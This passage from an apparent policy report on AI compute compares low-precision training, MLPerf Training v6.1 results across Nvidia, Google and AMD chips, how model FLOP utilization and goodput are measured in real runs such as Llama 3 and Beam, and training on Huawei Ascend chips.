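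A smaller speedup from 8-bit training reduces the H100's advantage over chips that lack 8-bit floating-point units. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has no such units, has about 79 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed. If 8-bit training made the H100 twice as fast, a 910C would equal 0.39 of an H100. If it made the H100 1.67 times as fast, a 910C would equal 0.47.

### Which formats developers use

Developers rarely publish the number formats of their largest models, so the evidence on adoption is incomplete. BF16 is the safest format to assume, because even the 4-bit recipes use it for part of every training step.

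FP8 is probably common in frontier pre-training. In 2025, Nvidia's researchers described FP8 training as widely adopted, and Epoch AI has a similar view of the major labs. Neither gives a count, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each be using FP8 for all, some or none of a given run.

The documented large-scale 4-bit training runs are Nvidia's own. In June 2026 the company knew of no stable NVFP4 run larger than its 550-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's reported 4-bit training of GPT-OSS is less certain, because *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* treats it as a rumour and notes that the training set-up is not publicly documented. Nvidia has open-sourced the NVFP4 software and many AI companies own Blackwell chips, so the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that other labs are not using NVFP4. This uncertainty matters for policy because counting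 4-bit speed more than doubles IFP's estimate of the American lead over China.

The evidence for 4-bit training also covers only part of a model's development. Fishman and colleagues switched to BF16 for the last 1.8 trillion of their 6.3 trillion pre-training tokens and kept using it for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Agrusa and colleagues limit their conclusions to pre-training. As developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, these experiments apply to a smaller share of that compute.

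## Benchmarks that run the same job on different chips

The large low-precision experiments used Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia ran most of the experiments itself. Comparing chipmakers requires a test in which each one runs the same training job.

### How MLPerf Training works

The main public test is MLPerf Training, which the industry consortium MLCommons organizes. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, it measures how fast systems can train models to a target quality. MLCommons sets a model, a data set and a target score, and each entrant trains the model on its own system. The result is the number of minutes the system takes to reach the target score.

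A time-to-train result includes losses that tokens per second does not measure. If a number format makes each step twice as fast but the model needs 36 percent more tokens to reach the same quality, tokens per second doubles, but training finishes only 1.47 times as fast.

Chipmakers, server makers and cloud companies all submit results to MLPerf Training. In the closed division, they train the same reference model, and its "available" category includes only hardware that customers can buy or rent, as CoreWeave explains. MLCommons (2026) describes the suite as open-source and peer-reviewed and its tasks as full-system tests, so a result reflects the network and the software as well as the chip.

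Version 6.1, from November 2026, has seven tasks. Entrants pre-train three language models, fine-tune a fourth, improve a fifth by reinforcement learning, and train an image generator and a recommendation system. The largest pre-training task uses DeepSeek-V3, which activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

### The largest systems

Nvidia entered the biggest system, with 10,240 GB300 GPUs, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA skaliert bis 10.240 GPUs und Google hält Schritt*. Google's largest had 8,192 TPUv7 chips, which MLPerf lists as TPU7x. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Microsoft Azure also ran 10,240 GPUs, in GB200 systems. Nvidia's new Rubin chips appeared in clusters of up to 1,024.

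The largest AMD system had 128 MI355X chips. Hardwareluxx attributes the small size to a weakness of AMD's current generation, which lacks the rack-scale links that AMD plans for its next one. It also cautions that the sizes of particular entries are weak evidence of how far each design could scale.

The DeepSeek-V3 task gives the best comparison between Nvidia and Google chips. The table combines times from Hardwareluxx, CoreWeave and IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. The last column shows the total chip time the job used (chips multiplied by minutes).

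| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 256 | about 48 | about 12,200 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,180 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,220 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,530 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,130 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2,048 | 5.03 | 10,300 |
| Google TPUv7 | 4,096 | 2.62 | 10,730 |
| Google TPUv7 | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,930 |
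| Nvidia Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 4,130 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,240 |

The GB200 time is an estimate from CoreWeave's statement that its 256 Rubins, which took 17.65 minutes, were 2.7 times as fast as its 256 GB200s.

Ten times as many GB300s finish the job only 5.8 times as fast. The job stays the same size, so each chip in a larger cluster has less to calculate, while the exchanges between chips take nearly as long. Engineers call this strong scaling. Frontier developers usually give a larger cluster a larger job, which is called weak scaling and loses less efficiency. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports a weak-scaling test in which MFU on a 405-billion-parameter model stayed at about 54 percent as the cluster grew from 576 to 2,304 H100s. The drop in efficiency at 10,240 chips therefore overstates the loss a cluster of that size would have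 on a frontier run.

### Measured speed against rated speed

In runs on 8,192 chips each, the GB300 was 11 percent faster than the TPUv7, nearly the same as its advantage of about 10 percent in peak 8-bit speed. Based on TPP, it should have been 65 percent faster.

The match may be partly luck, because both clusters were losing efficiency at that size. In smaller entries, 2,048 TPUs used 25 percent more chip time than 1,024 GB300s, which suggests a wider gap. That figure is probably a little too high, since the GB300s would have lost some efficiency at 2,048 chips. A GB300 lead of 11 to 25 percent is still much closer to the 8-bit prediction than to the TPP prediction.

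Nvidia's own generations fit a different pattern. The table sets measured speed per chip on DeepSeek-V3 against the ratios that the specification sheets predict.

| Comparison | Measured | By 16-bit speed | By 8-bit speed | By TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 ÷ TPUv7 | 1.1 to 1.25 | – | 1.1 | 1.65 |
| GB300 ÷ GB200 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Rubin ÷ GB300 | 1.9 to 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

The GB300 differs from the GB200 mainly in its faster 4-bit units and larger memory, yet it trained DeepSeek-V3 about 1.5 times as fast. Google's cloud division ran the GB300s and CoreWeave ran the GB200s, so some of the difference could come from the operators. But NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* also reports a gain of up to 1.6 times at equal scale in the June 2026 round. NVIDIA says it has trained in 4 bits for MLPerf since November 2025, which probably explains much of the gain.

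The MLPerf results conflict with the run by Fishman and colleagues, where NVFP4 made training only about 20 percent faster than BF16 and the GB300's extra 4-bit speed would have added almost nothing. Nvidia's engineers tune their MLPerf entries closely, and a benchmark run ends before a gap in model quality has much time to build up. The MLPerf results are good evidence that software can use the 4-bit units, but it is still unclear whether the speed-up would last through months of training.

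If the GB300 does benefit from its 4-bit units, Google must be doing more training per unit of peak 8-bit speed than Nvidia is. CoreWeave's GB200s used about 18 percent more chip time than Google's TPUs, although the GB200 has about 10 percent more peak 8-bit speed and CoreWeave's cluster was an eighth of the size.

Rubin has the largest gap between rated and measured speed. By 8-bit speed, a Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100e and a GB300 as 2.5, a ratio of 3.5. On DeepSeek-V3, a Rubin did the work of about two GB300s, and NVIDIA (2026) reports that it was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the six other tasks. If a company buys Rubins early, its share of the world's H100e would therefore grow much faster than its training speed. Rubin's measured advantage will probably grow as its software matures. A summary on NVIDIA's page mentions later reruns that were already faster on three tasks, though MLCommons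 has not verified them.

### The reinforcement-learning task

Version 6.1 is the first round with a reinforcement-learning task. Entrants start from Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, and train it on coding problems until it reaches 69 percent accuracy. They use GRPO, a method that scores each of the model's answers against its other answers to the same problem.

The entries vary too much in size to be very useful for comparing chips. CoreWeave finished in 22.78 minutes with 256 GB200s, Google in 18.02 minutes with 640 TPUs, and Nvidia in 10.44 minutes with 1,024 Rubins. The Rubin cluster used nearly twice as much chip time as CoreWeave's GB200s, although each Rubin is much faster. Hardwareluxx found that adding Rubins or GB300s sped up this job far less than it did DeepSeek-V3, and it suspects the job itself is hard to split up. Google reports that it generated code and updated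 the model at the same time, so its training chips spent less than 3 percent of the time waiting. Its model scored 76.5 percent, well above the target, so some of Google's time may have gone to unnecessary training.

In the only comparison at equal size, 64 Rubins were 1.4 times as fast as 64 GB300s. The roofline calculation would suggest a larger gain for a job that mixes text generation with updates, somewhere between Rubin's 1.6-fold advantage in 16-bit speed and its 2.75-fold advantage in memory bandwidth. Immature software could explain the shortfall, as could time spent running the model's code to score it, which depends little on the GPU.

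### Where AMD can be compared

Fine-tuning Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, is the only task in which several Nvidia and AMD chips appear in equal numbers. Entrants use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With eight chips each, Rubin was fastest, followed in order by the GB300, AMD's MI355X and MI350X, and Nvidia's older H200 NVL. The MI355X was about 20 percent faster than the MI350X. In an earlier round, AMD's MI325X matched the H200 on fine-tuning, and IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* took this to mean that AMD was one generation behind.

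Fine-tuning on eight chips runs inside a single server, so it does not test the network between servers that a frontier run depends on. AMD entered no results for DeepSeek-V3 or the reinforcement-learning task. Its chips may do well at frontier scale, but MLPerf has no data on this.

AMD's older MI300X shows why rated speed cannot substitute for benchmark results. Blablová and Rahman list its 16-bit peak at 1,307 trillion operations a second, about a third more than the H100's, yet SemiAnalysis judged it less useful than the H100 for large training runs.

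### Software gains on the same chips

Installed chips can become faster. Hardwareluxx reports that AMD raised performance on the same hardware by about 20 percent between MLPerf rounds, and Nvidia by 20 to 85 percent, depending on the task. It credits part of the gains to AI coding agents that now monitor and tune the software.

Nvidia's published time for DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GPUs fell from 2.02 minutes in June 2026 to 1.53 in November, a 32 percent gain in speed. For the June run, a results table from Nvidia lists the GB300, but the company's benchmark page lists the GB200. If the June run used GB200s, newer hardware produced part or all of that gain. The 32 percent falls within the range that Hardwareluxx gives but does not confirm it.

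Patel and Nishball's report for SemiAnalysis cites a cleaner measurement. Nvidia's engineers wrote test scripts and ran them on 128 H100s in the company's own cluster, using successive versions of its training software. The job was training GPT-3, an older model with 175 billion parameters.

| MFU on GPT-3 | January 2024 | December 2024 | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 34% | 54% | 57% |
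| 8-bit (FP8) | 29.5% | 39.5% | 34% |

The chips did not change during that year, and Patel and Nishball credit the improvement to two kinds of software work. Engineers wrote better kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on the chip, and combined several operations in one kernel. They also rewrote the routines for exchanging data to use fewer of the GPU's processing units, leaving more free for arithmetic.

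Software gains on the H100 slowed as the chip aged. Performance on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025, almost two years after Nvidia began shipping H100s in volume. Owners of new chips can therefore expect larger gains from software than owners of old ones. An early 2024 total of H100 capacity understated what the same chips could do a year later.

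These tests also help show how much faster 8-bit training is. Each MFU is relative to the peak of its own format, so the December 2024 results correspond to about 780 trillion useful operations a second in 8 bits and 530 trillion in 16 bits, a ratio of 1.46. On Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, MFU was about 43 percent in 8 bits and 54 percent in 16, which makes 8-bit training 1.6 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives a similar result. At 54 percent MFU, on chips that reach 75 percent of peak on large matrices, multiplication takes about 72 percent of the step's time, so doubling its speed makes the whole step 1.56 times as fast. Counting an H100 at its 8-bit speed therefore doubles its rating, while training speeds up by only about half.

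Performance also depends on who operates the chips. Patel and Nishball found that Google's cloud service for H100s had an MFU about 10 percent below average on a model the size of Llama 70B, and 15 to 20 percent below on a small mixture-of-experts model. CoreWeave's 256 Rubins took 9 percent longer on DeepSeek-V3 than the other 256-chip Rubin entry. These differences between operators using the same chip are about as large as the gap between the GB300 and the TPUv7.

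### The GB200's first year

New chips can take a long time to become useful for large training runs. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that no one had yet completed a large-scale training run on GB200 NVL72 racks, which use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Developers were still using H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs for frontier models.

The main problem was the copper backplane, the wiring that joins a rack's 72 GPUs through NVLink. It was still unreliable after long tests before handover, and operators had poor tools for finding the faults. Patel and Nishball expected Nvidia and its partners to fix this quickly, and later evidence supports them. Pedersen and colleagues followed a 711-hour run on 6,144 GB200s, and Azure's MLPerf entry used 10,240.

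In the meantime, racks that analysts had already added to their owners' compute stock could not do the job companies most wanted them for. The GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's rated speed at both 8-bit and 16-bit precision. Patel and Nishball estimated that it cost about 1.6 times as much per GPU to own and run, so its speed advantage could shrink by more than a third before it did less work per dollar than the H100. They treated downtime and engineers' lost hours as one of the main costs in that comparison.

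### CUDA, CANN and the Ascend 910C

Nvidia's software gains came through CUDA, the platform that developers use to program its GPUs. CUDA includes libraries for multiplying matrices and for exchanging data between chips. When code written in PyTorch, the most common tool for building AI models, multiplies matrices, the matrix library picks a kernel, a routine that runs on the GPU, to suit the size of the matrices and the type of chip. A poor kernel leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle, so the same chip runs at a lower share of its peak.

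Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, which it introduced twelve years later, in 2019. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers describe CANN as unstable, poorly documented and prone to crashes, and it works with fewer outside tools. Huawei has sent engineers to large customers, including Baidu and Tencent, to help move their CUDA code to CANN. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips for running models and save their Nvidia GPUs for training.

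The best-known measurement of the gap is DeepSeek's reported finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60 percent of an H100's performance. The origin of this figure is unclear. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes in one place that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100 and in another that the H100 is 60 percent better, which would put the 910C at 62.5 percent. He doesn't specify the model, number format or number of chips in the test, and neither do Blablová and Rahman.

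The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is 76 percent of the H100's, but its measured speed is 60 percent of the H100's, so it delivers about a fifth less per rated operation. The H100 reaches 70 to 75 percent of its peak, which implies that the 910C reaches 56 to 60 percent of its own.

Software is the most likely reason the 910C falls short of the H100, at least for running models. The 910C reads its memory at 3.2 terabytes a second, almost as fast as the H100, so the roofline formula predicts that the two would generate text at nearly the same speed. The 910C's result, 60 percent of the H100's, is well below that. If the cause is Huawei's CANN software, the company could narrow the gap without making a better chip, much as Nvidia sped up the H100 through software in 2024. No published test has tracked the 910C's performance over time.

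### Short runs by expert teams

MLPerf entrants are usually the companies that know the hardware best, and they choose which tasks to enter, which cluster to use and how to divide the work. Their results are therefore close to the best that current software can do, and an ordinary customer should expect less. Entrants' statements about their own results should also be read with caution. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) includes a note that these statements do not reflect MLCommons' views.

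The H100 tests show a similar advantage. Nvidia's scripts reached 54 percent MFU on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 2,304 GPUs, while Meta reported 41 percent when it trained the model on 16,000. Meta's cluster was about seven times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning.

Benchmark runs are also too short to include most failures. Nvidia's 10,240 GB300s ran for 83 seconds, or about 236 GPU-hours. At Meta's failure rate of 2 per 100,000 GPU-hours, a run of that size has about a 1 in 200 chance of a failure. An MLPerf time therefore leaves out nearly all the losses that goodput measures.

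Short runs also hide problems with low precision, so a 4-bit recipe could do well in MLPerf and still fail in a full training run. At their full 16-bit peak, 1,024 GB300s could train DeepSeek-V3 on about 5.6 billion tokens in the eight minutes they needed for the benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model that Agrusa and colleagues trained entirely in 4 bits diverged only after 300 billion tokens.

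Nvidia's chips also dominate the entries, with 80 percent of closed-division submissions according to the summary on Nvidia's page. Nvidia was the only company to enter every task, and Google is the main point of comparison. Hardwareluxx's list of the largest systems includes no chips from Amazon or Huawei, so MLPerf results can't be used to check the rated speed of the Chinese chips that matter most for national shares of compute. Evidence on training with Huawei's chips comes mainly from developers who have trained whole models on them.

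## Reports from large training runs

Technical reports on finished models cover the failures and slow stretches that short benchmarks miss. In some, developers state how much of their chips' peak speed they used and how much time they lost.

### Calculating MFU for a real run

An outsider can work out a run's model FLOP utilization (MFU) from four numbers:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s of one chip)

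*Mecellem Models* (2026) reports the figures needed to calculate model FLOP/s utilization (MFU) for a small run. Its developers continued training Qwen3, a family of open models, on Turkish text, using H100s in the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona. In the fastest phase, 400 H100s processed 7.35 million tokens a second. The model had 1.7 billion parameters, so each token needed about 10.2 billion operations, for a total of 75 quadrillion operations a second. The chips' combined 16-bit peak was 396 quadrillion, so the MFU was about 19 percent.

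Reports on larger models often give the total number of tokens and the length of the run instead of a speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, is an example. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token, so pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Reflection's 6,144 Nvidia GB300s could have done this in 2.8 days at their 16-bit peak, but the run took 21.9 days.

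Reflection counts 77 percent of that time as productive, or 16.9 days, which gives an MFU of 17 percent. Reflection reports an average MFU of 18 percent. The two figures agree if the 77 percent applies to the 20.2 days left after subtracting 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. Either way, the chips delivered about 13 percent of their 16-bit peak over the three weeks.

An outside count of chips would include spares and give an even lower share. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the others as spares, which ran less important jobs in the meantime. The 96 racks hold 6,912 GPUs, or about 17,500 H100e at 8 bits. On average, the run did as much work as about 1,800 H100s running constantly at their 16-bit peak.

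### The published figures

Google popularized MFU with its 2022 report on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. The table compares PaLM's MFU with later figures. The last column shows each chip's useful speed in trillions of operations per second, calculated as its peak speed times the MFU.

| Run | Model type | Chips | Peak used | MFU | Useful speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, PaLM (2022) | dense | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% | 130 |
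| ByteDance, MegaScale (2024) | dense | 12,288 A100 | 16-bit | 55% | 170 |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | dense | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 38–43% | 380–425 |
| Huawei, Pangu Ultra (2025) | dense | 8,192 Ascend | probably 16-bit | over 52% | about 200 |
| Huawei, Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | mixture-of-experts | about 6,000 Ascend | probably 16-bit | 30% | about 120 |
| *Mecellem Models*, 4-billion-parameter model (2026) | dense | H100 | 16-bit | 19% | 185 |
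| Reflection, Beam (2026) | mixture-of-experts | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 21% | 470 |

The Ascend figures assume that both runs used the 910B, the model before the 910C, and that its 16-bit peak is about 390 trillion operations a second, half the 910C's. Huawei also made slower versions of the 910B. The 910 generation has no 8-bit floating-point units, so the denominator is probably a 16-bit peak.

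The large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, reached an MFU of 38 to 55 percent. The two mixture-of-experts models reached 21 and 30 percent. According to CoreWeave, models with many small experts usually fall well below dense models of similar size, because sending tokens to the right experts takes time away from matrix multiplication. Developers accept the lower MFU because these models need fewer operations to reach a given quality. A low MFU on a mixture-of-experts model is therefore a poor indicator of how good a model the chips could have produced.

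The last column matters more than MFU for comparing chips. ByteDance's A100s had a higher MFU than Meta's H100s, but each did less than half as much useful arithmetic per second. Reflection's GB300s have 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit peak, but each did only about 1.2 times as much useful arithmetic per second as the H100s that trained Llama 3. Much of that gap probably comes from the type of model.

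### Why two MFU figures may not be comparable

Two developers can measure the same performance and publish different utilization percentages, partly because they divide by different peaks. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) uses the chip's peak in the run's own number format. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always uses the 16-bit peak, as Reflection does. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that a fast 4-bit run can score above 100 percent when divided by the 16-bit peak.

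Even the 16-bit peak of one chip can vary. Reflection divides by 2,250 trillion operations a second, the figure for the standalone B300, while *Format-Aware Fusion* uses 2,500 trillion for a GPU in a Blackwell rack. Using the higher figure would lower Beam's result from 21 percent of peak to 19 percent.

Developers also count operations differently. The shortcut of six operations per parameter per token leaves out a part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For an 8-billion-parameter model reading 8,192 tokens at a time, *Format-Aware Fusion* counts 45.0 billion operations per token for the parameters and 12.9 billion for attention. A training run of this model with 40 percent utilization under the shortcut would have 51 percent under the fuller formula.

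Reflection leaves attention out of its MFU formula because attention made up only about 2 percent of the operations in pre-training. In a later stage, when the model trained on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, MFU fell to 7.7 percent. Some of that fall may come from the formula, because attention, which it omits, makes up more of the work as texts get longer.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the parameters that each token uses. Counting all 501 billion of Beam's parameters would give an MFU of about 450 percent, which is impossible, but a smaller counting mistake can produce a wrong number that looks plausible.

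Utilization figures also differ in whether they count recomputed work. If memory is short, the software can discard some results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. A step that repeats the whole forward pass does four units of arithmetic where the model requires three. MFU counts only the three, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts all four. PaLM's HFU was about 58 percent and its MFU 46 percent. MFU is the right measure for estimating usable capacity because repeating a calculation doesn't train the model further.

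According to CoreWeave, the "GPU utilization" in ordinary monitoring tools is the share of time a chip is running any program at all, so a GPU can show nearly 100 percent while its arithmetic units are mostly idle. A news report that a company's GPUs are 90 percent utilized is therefore weak evidence of its MFU.

MFU also depends on the period measured. Beam's 21 percent describes steady training, while the 18 percent average includes the slow periods after restarts. An analyst who multiplies MFU by goodput should use the average, since goodput doesn't account for that slowness.

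### Applying a 16-bit MFU to an 8-bit total

Most published MFUs are relative to the 16-bit peak, so applying one to the 8-bit peak of a stock of H100s doubles the estimate of useful capacity. For example, the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 had a 16-bit peak of 1.62 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At an MFU of 41 percent, they did 6.6 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Meta put the training of the largest model at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 66 days at that speed. Applying the 41 percent to the 8-bit peak would give 33 days, which is too short because Meta's published record of interruptions covers 54 days of the run.

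Converting to H100 equivalents (H100e) doesn't remove the problem, because the analyst has to convert back to operations at the end. Multiplying an 8-bit H100e total by the H100's 16-bit speed works for chips that are exactly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The B300, for example, counts as 2.27 H100e, and 2.27 × 989 trillion gives its true 16-bit speed of about 2,250 trillion operations per second.

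The same method fails for Nvidia's Rubin, whose 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed. A Rubin counts as 8.8 H100e, which converts to 8,700 trillion operations a second, but its 16-bit peak is only 4,000 trillion. Applying a 16-bit MFU to the converted figure would overstate the usable capacity of a stock of Rubins by a factor of 2.2. Starting from a total in TPP would overstate the B300's usable capacity by a factor of 1.5.

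The safest method is to multiply the number of each kind of chip by its 16-bit speed and then by the 16-bit MFU. If the developer trains in 8 bits, the analyst needs an MFU from 8-bit runs, which is lower, as in Nvidia's H100 tests.

### Interruptions and goodput

Meta's Llama 3 report describes a 54-day period in which the training job stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 47 were for planned maintenance and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 59 percent of the unexpected stops, software bugs 13 percent, and network switches and cables 8 percent.

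Meta reports an effective training time of over 90 percent despite several failures a day. Its software restarted the job automatically in nearly every case, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. Goodput can therefore stay high even when failures are frequent, as long as each one interrupts training only briefly.

Beam's pre-training lost more time on fewer chips. The run restarted 103 times, about once every 4.7 hours excluding time when the cluster did other work. That is about 3.5 restarts per 100,000 GPU-hours, compared with Meta's 2 failures. Reflection lists power faults that took down the whole fleet, failed switches inside racks, and login credentials that expired during the run. Some network failures froze the job without an error message, so it sat idle until a timer ended it.

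The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step, about the same as the ten minutes assumed in the earlier calculation of failure losses. Finding the fault and rescheduling the job took 5.5 minutes, and starting the training program took 4.2. The cluster typically took 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of its normal MFU and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent. In 19 cases, it crashed again before it recovered.

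Reflection counts that slow recovery as lower MFU, so the 77 percent goodput figure understates the effect of the failures. MFU fell from 21 to 18 percent, a loss of about a seventh. Together, the lower goodput and MFU mean the run trained at about 66 percent of its uninterrupted speed.

Reflection eliminated much of the lost time by relaunching the job for the last fifth of its steps with better fault detection, new alert settings and a different checkpoint schedule. Goodput rose from 73.2 percent before the relaunch to 92.3 percent in the 3.4 days after it. The later period was short, but the chips were the same, so the results suggest that a developer's experience with a cluster can matter as much as the cluster's hardware.

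Some articles, such as The Next Web's *AI training efficiency*, include MFU in "goodput". By that definition, Beam's goodput was about 13 percent, and multiplying it by MFU would count MFU twice.

Beam's largest job, reinforcement learning, ran for about four weeks on some 10,500 GB300s and used more than twice as many GPU-days as pre-training. Between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs generated answers for every GPU that updated the model, so at least 80 percent of the chips were running inference. This is somewhat higher than the 73 percent in the earlier roofline example. MFU from pre-training is therefore a poor guide to how efficiently such a job uses its chips.

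Failures also do less damage in reinforcement learning. Reflection recorded 99 failures, and its software fixed 89 of them without human help. Only about 16 percent hit the chips that trained the model, where a failure forces the whole job to restart. When a chip that generates answers fails, the software can replace its group while training continues.

These clusters are smaller than the sites that leading developers now use. Developers with clusters of 100,000 chips or more have published little about their goodput, so estimates for that size still depend on calculation and simulation.

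### Estimating utilization from the chips themselves

All the figures above come from developers who calculated their own MFU. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia propose a check that requires no information about the model. Nvidia's chips record the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, are active. The researchers multiply this share by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. If the tensor cores are active half the time and the clock runs at 80 percent of its maximum, the chip is using 40 percent of its peak FLOP/s.

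The MFU estimate was first tested on 3,500 matrix multiplications of known size, run on H100s and GB200s in several number formats. It came within 1 to 3 percentage points of the true MFU. It was usually slightly high because chips process matrices in fixed-size tiles and fill the gaps with zeros, which the counter includes as work. Correcting for this reduced the error to 2 percentage points or less in nearly all cases.

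The results were less consistent for real jobs. The team compared its estimate with the MFU that training software reported for 608 jobs on 8 to 5,888 H100s, and the correlation was 0.53. It rose to 0.78 after the team excluded 82 jobs whose operations the software had counted wrongly. The team found specific mistakes in these counts, though excluding cases that disagree tends to raise a correlation anyway.

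One mistake involved a mixture-of-experts model that compressed its data from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. The software counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048, which made the count about three times too high. It gave one such job an MFU of 54 percent, which made the job look like one of the most efficient in the fleet. The chips' counters showed 26 percent, and the corrected formula gave 18 percent.

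The software also miscounted a model that mixed several types of layer. It treated each layer as a standard attention layer with a dense block, and reported 24.5 percent when the counters showed 15.6. After the team fixed the formula, the software reported about 18 percent for later jobs with a similar design, within a percentage point of the counters.

Both errors made MFU look higher than it was. In another job, which trained a model to generate video, the software reported 26 percent and the counters 34 percent. The software had left out recomputed work, and including it raised its figure to 33 percent. The researchers treat this as a correction, but the usual definition of MFU excludes recomputed work, so 26 percent was right. The counters measure all the arithmetic a chip does, including repeated work, so their figure is closer to HFU.

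The study also gives a better idea of ordinary performance than developers' reports do, with an average MFU of 25 percent across the 608 jobs. A separate review of large Nvidia clusters found an average of about 20 percent over two weeks, although only a fifth of the workloads had a reported MFU. The reviewers considered 35 to 50 percent healthy. Developers are more likely to publish runs that went well, and they often tune the largest runs for months. The 40 to 55 percent in reports on dense models is therefore a better guide to what a skilled team can reach than to what most training jobs achieve.

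Some of the waste is easy to fix once someone notices it. In one robotics job on 256 H100s, a forgotten debugging setting made the chips check every exchange of data over a slow connection. Removing the setting raised utilization by 2.5 times.

### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei has published two detailed accounts of training large models on its own chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. After arranging the work so that chips spent less time waiting for one another, the engineers reached about 43 percent MFU. They raised this to over 52 percent by merging small operations into larger ones and overlapping calculation with communication.

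Huawei's run needed about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 75 days at 52 percent of the peak assumed in the table. The same number of H100s, working as fast as Meta's did on Llama 3, would take about 37 days. This type of Ascend is rated at roughly 0.4 H100e by 16-bit speed and did about half an H100's work. The comparison is rough because Meta's cluster was larger and its model was three times the size. Still, Huawei's run gives no sign that Ascend chips must lose a larger share of their rated speed than H100s in dense training.

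Mixture-of-experts training proved harder. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that MFU for a 718-billion-parameter model rose from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 chips to 30 percent on about 6,000. Tokens per second per chip also rose by a factor of about 1.6, consistent with the MFU gain. Much of the improvement came from sending less data between servers. Huawei later used the same methods on a smaller model, and *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35 percent relative increase in MFU.

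Huawei's engineers also chose the model to suit the chip. They simulated about 10,000 possible designs and picked one that balanced calculation, memory and communication. Training speed differed by nearly 15 percent between two candidates that were identical except that one had 61 layers and the other 66. MFU therefore depends partly on whether a developer can design a model around its hardware. The simulation predicted 15.5 seconds for a forward and backward pass that took 17.2 seconds on the real cluster.

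These results come from Huawei, which designed the chips and wrote their software. Other developers seem to have had more trouble. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with encouragement from Chinese authorities, but could not complete a successful run. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The newspaper linked the problems to unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and weaker software.

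The report relies on unnamed sources and gives no MFU or failure rate. If it is accurate, the problem was keeping a long run going at all, which the MFU of a successful run does not measure.

Some developers outside Huawei have since reported success. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, says it trained its TeleChat3 mixture-of-experts models on Ascend chips. The largest has over a trillion parameters, and the report on the models appeared in December 2025. In January 2026, the Chinese AI company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator it says it trained entirely on Ascend hardware. Both are the developers' own claims, but they make it hard to argue that only Huawei can train large models on its chips. Results have still varied widely between operators. Huawei reached 30 to 52 percent of peak in its own runs, while DeepSeek reportedly got no finished model from its attempt. An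 analyst estimating what a stock of Ascends can do should therefore give more weight to who operates the chips than to any single discount for the hardware.

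## Whole fleets: unpowered, idle and diverted chips

MFU and goodput describe only chips that are working on a training run. A company's compute stock also includes chips that are stored in warehouses, idle, serving customers or rented to another company. Few companies publish how their stock is divided among these groups, so the evidence comes mostly from leaked documents, financial filings and outside estimates.

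### Chips waiting for power

Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming that chips take one or two quarters to install.

The share that is running depends on how fast the stock grows as well as on how long installation takes. With steady growth, the formula is:

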